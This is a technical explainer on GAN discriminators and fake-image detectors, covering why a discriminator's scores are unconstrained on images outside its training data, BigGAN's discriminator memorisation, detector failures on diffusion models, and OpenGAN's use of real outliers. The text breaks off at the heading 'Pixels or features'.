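# Adversarial examples from generative adversarial networks and the limits of discriminators on off-distribution images

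## What a discriminator learns and what an adversarial example is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained on a collection of images to make new images of the same kind. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number that should be high for images from the collection and low for images from the generator. The two networks train together. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to better separate the two sets of images, and the generator's weights to produce images that the discriminator scores highly. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the scheme in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tried it on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs.

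A discriminator learns to tell the real images in its training collection from the output of one generator. It may give almost any score to an image from anywhere else, so it isn't a reliable general test of whether an image is real. Ordinary image classifiers have a related weakness. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can often change its answer by altering a correctly classified image so slightly that people barely notice. Such an altered image is the original kind of adversarial example.

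### The training game

Write p for the probability density of real images and q for that of generated images. The latent code z is the random vector that goes into the generator, G(z) is the image that comes out, and D(x) is the discriminator's output for an image x, a number between 0 and 1. The original GAN objective is

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E_p is an average over real images and E_z an average over latent codes. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so the discriminator does best with outputs near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones. Confident mistakes are expensive: an output of 0.9 on a real image costs 0.105, and an output of 0.1 costs 2.303. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers V by making images for which D(G(z)) is high.

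Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Each round draws a batch of latent codes and a batch of real images and moves the discriminator's weights a step up the gradient of V, then draws fresh latent codes and moves the generator's weights a step down it. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per round but used one, which takes the least computation. They also recommended training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D(G(z)) is near 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. The alternative has the same fixed point but much stronger gradients. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the pure minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest. The discriminator's loss is the same in both versions, so the choice does not affect what follows.

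### The optimal discriminator is a ratio

Freeze the generator and ask what the best possible discriminator would output. Written as an integral over all images, the objective is

V = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

If D can be any function at all, its value at one image places no limit on its value at another, and one can maximise the integrand separately at each x. Put a = p(x), b = q(x) and y = D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when a(1 − y) = by, that is, when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum, and the optimal discriminator is

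D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the optimal discriminator, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), by q(x) shows that its output depends only on the ratio p(x)/q(x). Most discriminator networks compute the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), before their final sigmoid, and the optimal logit is log p(x) − log q(x). The output therefore depends on how probable the image is under p only relative to how probable it is under q.

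Goodfellow (2015), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, treats the discriminator as a classifier trained on an even mixture of real and fake samples. D∗(x) is therefore the probability that x came from the dataset, given that it came from either the dataset or this generator and that both were equally likely beforehand. If training used nine real images for every generated one, the ratio inside the formula would be nine times as large.

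*Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, a set of lecture notes by Aiylam, Alam and Wang (2018), lists the assumptions behind the derivation as a discriminator of unlimited expressive power, optimisation that finds the optimum, and a large number of examples. No actual network meets these assumptions. A bigger network or longer training would bring D closer to the ideal discriminator, but would not remove the problem described next, because the ideal discriminator has it too.

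Take "images" that consist of a single number. Let the real ones follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated ones N(1,1), the same curve shifted one unit to the right. The normalising constants cancel and

log p(x) − log q(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 1)²/2 = 0.5 − x

so that D∗(x) = 1/(1 + e^(x − 0.5)). Some values:

| x | p(x) | q(x) | p(x)/q(x) | D∗(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
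| −10 | 7.7 × 10⁻²³ | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷ | 36,000 | 0.99997 |
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.00013 | 33 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.054 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10⁻²³ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000075 | 0.000075 |

The optimal discriminator gives 0, the most typical real value, an output of only 0.62. It gives −10 an output of 0.99997, even though no dataset of feasible size would contain that value. The output depends only on the ratio of the real density to the generated density, and −10 is about 36,000 times less likely as a generated value than as a real one. The value 10 is exactly as improbable as −10 in the real data, but the discriminator rejects it with near certainty.

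The score at −10 also depends on the generator, even when the real data distribution is fixed. Suppose the generator has the right mean but twice the spread, so that q = N(0, 4). The log-ratio becomes log 2 − 3x²/8, and D∗(−10) drops to about 10⁻¹⁶. With half the spread, q = N(0, 0.25), the log-ratio is −log 2 + 3x²/2 and D∗(−10) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶⁰. The optimal discriminator therefore gives strange images low scores in directions where the generator's spread is too wide, and high scores where it is too narrow. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018) makes the same point about practical use, that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what its generator produced during training.

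### What happens at equilibrium

A better generator makes the discriminator less useful. If the generated mean in the example moves from 1 to a smaller value μ, the log-ratio becomes μ²/2 − μx. At x = −10 with μ = 0.1, the optimal output is 0.73. At μ = 0 the two curves coincide and the output is 1/2 for every x, however far x is from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, in general, the game reaches its optimum when q = p, where D∗ is 1/2 on the data and V is −log 4, about −1.386. The discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN would therefore give no information about its input.

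Real training runs do not reach the theoretical equilibrium, where the discriminator cannot tell real images from generated ones. Goodfellow pointed out that the convergence proof works in a space of functions where the problem is convex, and that for networks with adjustable weights the existing theory "does not specify what will happen". A trained discriminator therefore usually holds some information about the flaws its generator still had when training stopped. Those flaws vary from run to run, and nobody chose them to help detect unfamiliar images. Haloui and colleagues quote Goodfellow's warning that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things".

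### Images that neither source produces

In the Gaussian example, both densities are positive everywhere, so D∗ is defined at −10. With images, p(x) and q(x) are both zero over large regions. The integrand there is 0 · log D(x) + 0 · log(1 − D(x)), which is zero for any output strictly between 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't constrain the discriminator at those images. Goodfellow and colleagues note briefly in their proof that D need not be defined outside the supports of the two distributions (roughly, the sets where they put their probability). Their abstract says that D equals 1/2 "everywhere" at the optimum, but their proof shows this only where there is data.

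A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 256 levels for each there are about 10^7398 possible images. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this format, has 50,000 training images, and the generator adds however many it makes during training. The loss minimised in practice is a sum over these images, so strictly it constrains the discriminator only on them, and the discriminator's output on any other image is extrapolation.

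In the original GAN, the optimal discriminator's output at an image x depends only on the densities of real and generated images at x. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Song et al., 2018) explains why this is a problem for training. If the supports of the two distributions do not overlap, which the paper takes to be the usual case, the optimal discriminator outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one. Its gradient at a generated image then gives the generator no information about where the real images are. This is also a problem for scoring new images, because the optimum does not determine the discriminator's output outside the two supports.

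A trained network's output there depends on its architecture, its starting weights, and the path the optimiser took, including the lasting effects of training on cruder images from earlier versions of the generator. If the units are piecewise linear, the logit eventually becomes linear along any fixed direction, and unless its slope is zero, the output approaches full confidence that the image is real or that it is generated. Pixel values have limits, so no image can be infinitely far from the data, but nothing in the loss pulls the logit back towards zero, the value at which the discriminator rates real and generated as equally likely.

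A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a discriminator's scores can differ between nearby images. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study this constraint on a relative of the GAN discriminator associated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). At a finite L, a real image and a nearby generated image cannot get arbitrarily different scores, even when the two supports are disjoint. They show that as L grows, the optimal constrained discriminators converge to the unconstrained one on the two supports, along a subsequence where necessary. Their theorems do not cover points off the supports. At those points, the constraint guarantees only that an image's score differs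 from that of the nearest training image by at most L times the distance between them, which is a loose bound far from the data.

### Wasserstein critics and auxiliary classifiers

Many later GANs, including the one that Song and his co-authors used for their attacks, replace the probability with an unbounded score. The Wasserstein GAN calls its discriminator a critic. It trains on

min_G max_D E_p[D(x)] − E_z[D(G(z))], with D restricted to 1-Lipschitz functions

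and at the optimum the difference equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability mass to turn q into p. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced an earlier way of enforcing the restriction, which clipped the critic's weights to a fixed range, with a gradient penalty. Their critic minimises

E_z[D(G(z))] − E_p[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

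with λ = 10 in all their experiments and five critic steps for each generator step. Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. Enforcing the constraint everywhere is intractable, as they say, and along these lines it seemed sufficient and gave good results.

The gradient penalty worked for generating images, but it has clear limits for judging unfamiliar ones. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018) object in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves significant parts of the space unexamined. Early in training, when the generated images are still far from the real ones, the unexamined parts can include the area around the real images. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) adds that a critic trained with the penalty does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein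 distance.

The critic's score has no natural zero either. Adding a constant to D changes neither the difference in average scores nor the gradient, so a score of 3 is meaningless without the scores of known images for comparison. Even a perfectly enforced constraint would not fix the Gaussian example. If real data come from N(0,1) and generated data from N(1,1), the best 1-Lipschitz critic is D(x) = −x, up to a constant, because it achieves a difference of exactly 1, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. It gives 0 to the most typical real value and 10 to x = −10. The constraint prevents sudden jumps in the score, but the score still rises steadily as x moves left, away from the data.

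An auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, adds control over what the generator draws. The generator takes a class label y along with the latent code, and a second output, the auxiliary classifier c, predicts an image's class. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, combine this with the Wasserstein critic. The generator minimises

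−E[D(G(z, y)) + log c(y | G(z, y))]

so it gains when the critic scores the image highly and when the auxiliary classifier recognises the requested class. The critic and the auxiliary classifier together minimise the gradient-penalty loss above plus −E_p[log c(y | x)], the ordinary classification loss on labelled real images. Anyone implementing this from the background section of that paper should check the signs. As printed, the generator's objective would reward images that the auxiliary classifier fails to recognise, and the plain Wasserstein objective has the critic maximising its own gradient penalty.

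The auxiliary classifier gives each image probabilities that sum to one over the available classes. It therefore assigns a class even to an image that belongs to none of them, possibly with high confidence.

### Perturbation-based adversarial examples

A perturbation-based adversarial example for an ordinary classifier f, with no generator attached, starts from a test image x′ that f classifies correctly. The example is a second image x, within a small distance ε of x′, that people would still put in the same class but f puts in a different one. The distance can be the largest change to any one pixel (the l∞ norm), the Euclidean length of the change (l2), or the number of pixels changed (l0).

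A linear classifier shows why small changes to an image can be enough to change its label. Suppose the classifier separates sevens from ones in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "seven". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and that an image of a seven scores +1.0. If every pixel is shifted by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total (assuming no pixel reaches the end of its range), each shift lowers the score by only 0.002, but all 784 together lower it by 1.57. The new score is −0.57, so the classifier outputs "one", although a person still sees a seven, slightly grainy. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.06, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore be stable under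 random noise and still be fooled by a shift of the same size chosen to change its output.

Deep networks are often approximately linear over short distances. Song and colleagues recount that the first attacks solved an optimisation problem with a general-purpose method called L-BFGS. The later fast gradient sign method (FGSM) used the shortcut in the example. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that repeats smaller steps of this kind and keeps the result within ε of the original. All of these methods require access to the classifier's weights.

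A small ε makes the attack hard to notice and keeps the true label unchanged, since a seven with tiny changes is still a seven. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no such bound. They are images of any origin that people label correctly and the classifier labels wrongly, so someone has to establish what each image shows.

### Why accuracy does not carry over

Classifiers and discriminators are both limited by covariate shift, in which test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs but the rule that connects inputs to correct labels stays the same. Training makes the average error small under the training distribution. Another distribution gives different weights to the errors on individual inputs, so the average can be much larger. Suppose a classifier gets every image of some unusual kind wrong, and that kind makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. The classifier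 can still be 99.9% accurate on the training distribution, but if half of the test images are of that kind, it is wrong at least half the time. If the kind never occurs in training, errors on it don't add to the training error, and more data from the same source won't reveal them.

A classifier may still work on new images, because networks often generalise well beyond their training sets. How far they generalise has to be measured, and a good score on a random test set from the original source doesn't guarantee a good score on images from elsewhere.

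The term fits a target classifier, the one under attack, better than it fits a discriminator. A generated seven is still a seven, so it has a correct label even if it comes from a distribution unfamiliar to the classifier. A discriminator is trained on an even mixture of p and q to tell which of the two an image came from. For a photograph from some other collection, the correct answer is "neither", which the discriminator cannot output. A tester who counts "real" as the right answer for such a photograph has changed the labelling rule as well as the inputs.

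An attacker chooses the shift that is worst for the classifier. Ordinary covariate shift, such as a change of camera or season, occurs without regard to which images the classifier gets wrong. A search for adversarial examples selects only those images, however rare they are, so a low average error on any fixed distribution offers little protection against it.

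## Testing a discriminator on images it was not trained on

Training constrains a discriminator only on the real and generated images it sees, so anyone who wants to use it on other images has to measure how it scores them. The test takes little compute. The tester freezes the weights, runs the network on several separate sets of images, and records the share of each set that it scores as real. Fixed sets show how the network behaves when nobody is searching for images that fool it.

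### The procedure

Six sets cover most of what a tester needs.

| Set of images | What the share called "real" measures |
|---|---|
| Real training images | The baseline, which should be high |
| Held-out real images from the same collection | How much the baseline depends on those exact training images |
| Fresh images from the network's own generator | How often the network accepts what training penalised it for accepting |
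| Images from other generators | Whether it rejects generated images in general or only those of its own generator |
| Photographs from an unrelated collection | Its output on real photographs of other things |
| Random noise | Its output far from both training sets |

An ideal discriminator would classify the same share of training and held-out images as real, apart from sampling error, because both sets come from the same distribution. If a trained discriminator classifies a much larger share of its training images as real, it has memorised them to some extent.

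Unrelated photographs and noise come from neither the real dataset nor the generator, so the shares of them labeled "real" or "generated" should not count toward accuracy. Averaging the shares labeled correctly can mislead even for real and generated images. On an equal mix of the two, a network that always outputs "real" scores 50%, the same as the expected score from random guessing.

The threshold depends on the loss. With the original GAN loss, the natural threshold is a probability of 0.5, or a logit of zero. It is also zero with the hinge loss, common in later GANs, which pushes the scores of real images above +1 and those of generated images below −1. A Wasserstein critic has no natural threshold, so the tester has to set one using images of known origin, for instance at the score that 95% of held-out real images exceed. A histogram of the raw scores for each set is worth publishing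 alongside the shares because it shows whether a share near 50% comes from scores clustered around the threshold or from scores far from it on both sides.

Some discriminators also take a class label as input. Held-out photographs come with labels, but noise does not, so the tester has to choose one. Running the noise images under several labels shows how much the choice matters. All sets should go through the same resizing, cropping and compression, or the network may be reacting to traces of the file format. If the discriminator uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using averages over the images processed together, the tester should use the averages stored during training. Otherwise the network rescales a batch of pure noise using that batch's own averages.

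A share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. Results can vary more than that between training runs, so it helps to test several runs and several saved versions of each.

### BigGAN on its own validation set

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN. BigGAN was a class-conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and its generated ImageNet images were by far the best at the time. Its discriminator used the hinge loss and took the class label as an input.

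During training, the discriminator's loss drifted towards zero, and then, within a few hundred iterations, it jumped and the quality of the generated images collapsed. Brock and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising its training images. To test this, they ran discriminators from before the collapse on ImageNet's training and validation images and counted how many each classified as real. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on the training images but between 50% and 55% on the validation images, which come from the same source and differ only in that the discriminator never trained on them.

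The result held with every kind of regularisation they tried: penalties on the discriminator's gradient, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and two penalties on the weights. Strong enough settings prevented the collapse but made the images worse. A gradient penalty at its usual strength cut the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, by 45%, and the weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse cut it by 20%. All the models also used spectral normalisation, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, but this did not stop the discriminator's outputs from differing greatly between training and validation images.

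Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator memorises the training set. They don't consider this a defect, because they see the discriminator's job as giving the generator a useful learning signal, which doesn't require it to generalise. The gap of more than 40 points is good evidence of memorisation, because an ideal discriminator would show no gap.

Their description of the validation result as "no better than random guessing" needs more care. The validation set contains only real images, so a network that always answers "real" would score 100% on it, and accuracy can fall below 50%. Whether the discriminator can tell validation images from generated ones also depends on how many generated images it accepts as real. That share was probably small, since the hinge loss approaches zero only when the network scores nearly all generated images below −1. If it was 2%, a discriminator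 that accepts 52% of validation images would classify 75% of an equal mix correctly, well above chance. The AUROC, the probability that a random validation image scores higher than a random generated one, is a better summary statistic here because it does not depend on the threshold.

An appendix to the same paper gives a reason to test more than one saved version of the discriminator. The hinge loss gives no gradient for an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. As the discriminator nears perfect memorisation, the real images stop contributing, and the remaining gradient comes from generated images and pushes the scores down. Eventually many real images fall below the threshold, the loss jumps, and a large correction follows. Brock and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for periodic spikes they saw in the discriminator's weights. If this is right,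 the share of unfamiliar images that the discriminator classifies as real will rise and fall depending on when training stopped. They also tried a smaller discriminator and one with dropout, which should memorise less, but both made training worse.

### Why half and not none

A discriminator that had purely memorised its training set would accept only those images, so it would score close to 0% on the validation set. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raised this puzzle about the BigGAN figures. The poster, a self-described newcomer to GANs, at first wondered whether 50% might count as surprisingly good generalisation. A commenter replied that random guessing would score 50%, and that a score of 0% could be turned into 100% by reversing every answer. That would work on the validation set, but it would also make the network reject its training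 images and accept the generator's output, so it doesn't resolve the puzzle.

After that exchange, the author instead concluded that the discriminator's output is nonsensical for images outside its two training sets. The discriminator should accept nearly all validation images if it relied on features common to all ImageNet photographs, and almost none if it relied on features peculiar to the training images. It accepted about half, which matched neither prediction.

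That fits the theory, since the loss doesn't determine the output on other images. But the theory doesn't explain why the result stays at 50–55% across different regularisers, when a network could also classify every unfamiliar image as generated, or every one as real. Validation images may share some features with the training images and lack others, so that their scores fall between those of the training and generated images, with the threshold at zero passing through the middle of them.

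gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was working on a version of BigGAN at the time, proposed a softer kind of memorisation. The discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image, and the generator keeps approaching these images and being pushed back from ever smaller regions around them. A validation image would then pass if it happened to land inside one of the regions. He called this hand-waving himself. He also pointed to a fact that neither simple story explains. Training GANs on distorted copies of the images improves them, which makes sense if the discriminator learns what real images look like, but a discriminator that had learned this should do better than chance on validation images.

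BigGAN's discriminator for 128 by 128 pixel images is large enough to memorise which images were in its training set. The post also argues that the discriminator can't have stored the images, because it has far fewer parameters than the training set has bytes. It does have far fewer, with 88 million parameters against 63 gigabytes for about 1.28 million images at that resolution. But recognising an image as a member of the training set takes much less information than reproducing it, and the discriminator has about 69 parameters for each image.

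The same BigGAN design stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations on JFT-300M, a much larger collection from which Brock and colleagues used 292 million images. At 2,048 images per batch, 500,000 iterations are about 3.5 passes over the data, close to gwern's estimate. The ImageNet version collapsed after about 165,000 iterations, or about 260 passes. (Both counts assume one batch per iteration and would double if they included both of the discriminator steps BigGAN took for each generator step.) A discriminator has little chance to memorise an image in three or four passes, so the stability of the larger runs fits the idea that memorisation contributes to collapse. Testing the JFT-300M discriminators on validation images would help to settle this, but gwern guessed that nobody had done so.

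No one in the thread ran a new experiment, and two percentages aren't enough to decide between their interpretations. A tester could check directly by training two discriminators from different random starting weights and comparing their classifications of each validation image. If the classifications are unrelated and each network accepts 52% of the images, the networks will agree on about half of them. Much higher agreement would mean that the classifications depend on some property of the images, and the tester could then check whether accepted images are closer to a training image than rejected ones are.

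### Goodfellow's remark and an unseen digit

The warning that a discriminator is no general detector of odd inputs, because it can find only anomalies resembling its generator's output, predates BigGAN. Haloui and colleagues attribute it to the original GAN work's author, Ian Goodfellow, and cite a July 2017 online answer to the question of whether GANs work for outlier detection. Their reference names no website and lists the answer under the initials "G. Y.", which are not Goodfellow's, so the attribution rests on their word, though the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

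Haloui and colleagues also tested the claim, using a Wasserstein critic. Their first experiment used points in a plane, drawn from seven clusters arranged in a circle. They recorded the lowest and highest critic scores on the training points and treated any point that scored outside this range as anomalous. This method looked useful in two dimensions. They then trained a GAN on handwritten digits from 1 to 9 and gave the critic a test set that included zeros. The critic failed to separate the zeros from the other digits because their scores overlapped.

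They suggest that the number of dimensions may explain the different results, since a digit image has 784 pixels and a point in the plane has two coordinates. That may be part of the explanation, but the experiments also differ in how much the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. A zero is made of the same pen strokes as a six or a nine, whereas a point far from all seven clusters is unlike any of the training data. Only the zero's overall shape is new, and the critic never had to learn which overall shapes belong in the training data.

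### Detectors trained after the generator is finished

A fake-image detector is an ordinary classifier trained to tell a finished generator's images from photographs. Because the generator no longer changes, the detector can use any consistent flaw in its images to identify them. Researchers have tested these detectors on unfamiliar generators far more thoroughly than they have tested discriminators trained alongside a generator.

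Early results were encouraging. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images. Half were photographs, and half came from twenty versions of a GAN called ProGAN, one for each category of object. They then tested the classifier on images from eleven generators, including ProGAN. They ranked all test images by how fake the classifier scored them and measured average precision, which is higher when the generated images are nearer the top. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%.

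With random blurring and JPEG compression applied to half of the training images, the detector reached 98.5% on StyleGAN, 88.2% on BigGAN and 98.1% on GauGAN. Without these distortions, it reached only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. But the distortions lowered the score from 93.6% to 63.9% on a network that sharpens low-resolution images and from 98.2% to 66.3% on face swaps, so the mean over all eleven generators rose only from 90.1% to 90.8%. More varied training data helped more consistently. With the distortions in use, training on sixteen object categories instead of two raised the mean from 81.3% to 91.4%.

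The eleven generators also included two trained without adversarial training, directly on a perceptual loss, which measures how different two images look. The detector scored 98.9% and 99.5% on them, so what it had learned from ProGAN was evidently not specific to GANs. All eleven use convolutional layers to enlarge a small array step by step into a full image, and Wang and colleagues suggest that generators of this kind leave shared flaws.

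The pattern did not hold for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested the ProGAN-trained detector on newer generators and measured its accuracy on real and generated images separately.

| Source of the generated images | Real images called real | Generated images caught | Average |
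|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64% | 62.91% | 80.77% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.25% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% | 51.33% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% | 51.9% |
| DALL-E | 99.61% | 4.9% | 52.26% |

The detector averaged 51.33% for latent diffusion, close to chance, because it called almost every image real, whether a camera or a diffusion model had produced it. An operator who checked its results only on photographs would therefore think it nearly perfect. Ojha and colleagues describe "real" as a sink class, meaning a class to which a classifier assigns everything that lacks the marks of the other class.

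A detector can have high average precision on a generator's images and still miss many of them at the ordinary cut-off. In the GauGAN row, Wang and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 89.5% or 98.1%, depending on how often training applied the distortions, yet the same kind of detector missed about 41% of the images at that cut-off. This is possible because average precision depends only on how the detector ranks the images. If every generated image scores 0.3 for fakeness and every photograph 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 catches nothing. Moving the cut-off can recover part of such a loss, but it requires examples from the new generator, which the detector's operator often doesn't have. Even when Ojha and colleagues tuned the old detector's cut-off on the test images themselves, it did worse than their own method, which classifies images by the features of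 a network that was never trained to separate real from fake.

Ojha and colleagues looked for the cause in two places. First they took the detector's internal features, from the layer just before its output, for four sets of images: ProGAN's output, the photographs ProGAN had trained on, the output of a latent diffusion model, and photographs from that model's training collection. They plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours close. The plot showed one cluster of ProGAN images and another in which diffusion images and photographs were mixed together. The ProGAN cluster was much tighter, which they take as a sign that the detector had found a property common to ProGAN images but none common to photographs. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances or densities reliably, so the tightness is weak evidence. The mixing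 agrees with the table, which is stronger evidence than the plot.

For the second, they compared the fine detail of images from different sources. They subtracted a blurred copy of each image from the original, leaving only the fine detail. They then averaged the results over 2,000 images from each source and computed the frequency spectrum of each average, where any regularly repeating pattern shows up as bright spots. Images from two GANs, StarGAN and CycleGAN, had a clear repeating pattern. Images from two diffusion models lacked it, and their spectra looked more like those of photographs.

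Ojha and colleagues infer that the detector learned to check for this pattern. That was enough to classify the training images correctly, so training did not require the detector to learn what photographs look like. This would explain why it transfers well between GANs but fails on diffusion models. It remains a hypothesis, because the spectra show only that the pattern was there to be used, not that the detector used it. A direct test would be to add the pattern to photographs and count how many the detector then labels as fake.

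BigGAN's discriminator and the ProGAN-trained detector both produced figures close to 50%, but the discriminator classified nearly half of the ImageNet photographs it had not trained on as fake, whereas the detector classified more than 99% of photographs from a new collection as real. Some of this difference is probably due to the generator changing while the discriminator trains. The generator learns to remove whatever flaw the discriminator currently relies on, so few flaws last. A detector trained on the images of a finished generator can keep relying on the same flaw, and checking for one is the easiest way to reach a low training error.

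### Unseen generators in 2026

The 2023 figures describe a detector trained from a 2019 recipe, and newer detectors do much better. Most now start from large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) report accuracies on synthetic images of 93.6% for earlier work and 96.3% for their own method. If the test sets hold equal numbers of photographs and generated images, a detector with 96.3% accuracy catches at least 92.6% of the generated ones overall. This rules out a sink class on the 2023 scale across those test sets as a whole.

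A detector that averages 96.3% across twenty test generators could still score only 50% on one of them, if it scored 98.7% on the other nineteen. Shuai and colleagues write that detectors built on pretrained networks still degrade catastrophically on images from unfamiliar generation methods. They also measured their own method's performance themselves, on public benchmarks that other developers use too. The detector may do worse on a new generator outside those benchmarks, and the only way to know is to run it on that generator's images and count how many it identifies.

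Shuai and colleagues propose a different cause from the one Ojha and colleagues found. CLIP learned to represent what an image shows, such as whose face it is or what kind of object. Shuai and colleagues argue that a detector built on CLIP keeps sorting images by content even after further training on real and fake examples, and falls back on content when the traces of generation are faint. They call this semantic fallback. To measure it on faces, they took the average similarity between the features of images of the same person and subtracted the average similarity between those of different people. In CLIP's last layer, further training lowered this gap slightly on the training collection, from 0.333 to 0.317, but raised it on two collections not used in training, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413.

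These shifts are small and concern face manipulation, not whole generated scenes. Shuai and colleagues add that the detector errs more often on images whose features mostly reflect content, and that suppressing the content-related part of the features improves results on unfamiliar collections. The real and generated images in each test set should therefore show the same kinds of subject. If the photographs are mostly landscapes and the generated images mostly faces, a detector that sorts by content can score well without detecting any trace of generation.

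## Making a discriminator usable as a detector of unfamiliar images

An ordinary GAN's loss does little to constrain the discriminator's scores on unfamiliar images, so turning the discriminator into a working detector requires changes to its training or inputs. The builder has to decide when to stop training, which images to train against besides the generator's output, and whether the discriminator should take in pixels or another network's features. Most of the published gains came from information that an ordinary GAN lacks, such as real examples of unfamiliar images or features from a network trained on labels or captions.

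The usual setting is open-set recognition, in which a system has a fixed list of classes and must detect images that belong to none of them. Familiar images belong to the listed classes, and outliers are real images that do not.

### Real outliers as negatives

The simplest detector is a binary classifier trained, without a generator, to separate familiar images from a collection of outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named this approach outlier exposure in 2019. It works well when the training outliers resemble those that appear later, but it can fail when they don't. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) trained a classifier on raw pixels to distinguish TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. It separated new images from those two sources with an AUROC of 0.999. When tested with handwritten digits as the outliers, its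 AUROC was 0.100, which means it rated a random digit as more familiar than a random TinyImageNet photograph about nine times in ten.

OpenGAN adds a generator to supply further negatives. Its loss has three parts:

max_D min_G E_familiar[log D(x)] + λ_o E_outlier[log(1 − D(x))] + λ_G E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator is trained to give high outputs on familiar images and low outputs on real outliers and generated images, while the generator is trained to raise the discriminator's outputs on generated images. The weights λ_o and λ_G set how much the real outliers and the generated images count, respectively. The loss reduces to outlier exposure when λ_G = 0 and to an ordinary GAN loss when λ_o = 0. Kong and Ramanan call the detector from the second case OpenGAN-0.

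The pointwise argument that gave p/(p + q) for the original GAN also works here. If o is the density of the outliers, the ideal discriminator is

D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λ_o o(x) + λ_G q(x))

Suppose the generator improves until q = p. With no outliers and λ_G = 1, the discriminator outputs 1/2 on familiar images, as in an ordinary GAN, which is uninformative. With λ_o = 1 and λ_G = 0.05, a setting Kong and Ramanan often chose, it outputs about 0.95 on a familiar image that resembles no outlier, and 0 on an outlier that resembles no familiar image. Including real outliers in the loss therefore keeps the discriminator useful even when the generator is perfect. The loss still doesn't determine the output where the densities of familiar, generated and outlier images are all zero.

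### When to stop

OpenGAN-0 has no outliers in its loss, so its quality depends heavily on which checkpoint (saved version of the network) the builder keeps. Kong and Ramanan tried the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. On three datasets, they measured how well checkpoints from 50 epochs of training separated real images from generated ones and familiar images from outliers. Checkpoints from the middle of training did best on outliers. The two measures did not correlate, so the training loss does not show when to stop.

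They blame the instability of GAN training and the equilibrium at which a discriminator can no longer tell familiar images from generated ones. The equilibrium is a poor explanation of these runs, because the discriminators still easily separated generated images from real ones. More likely, the scores of outliers drifted as the weights changed, because the loss did not constrain those scores.

The remedy in the OpenGAN paper is to test every checkpoint on a validation set of real familiar images and real outliers, and keep the one that separates the two groups best. The full OpenGAN, which includes outliers in its loss, seems to need this selection less, since its last checkpoint did well in the paper's tests across datasets.

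### Pixels or features

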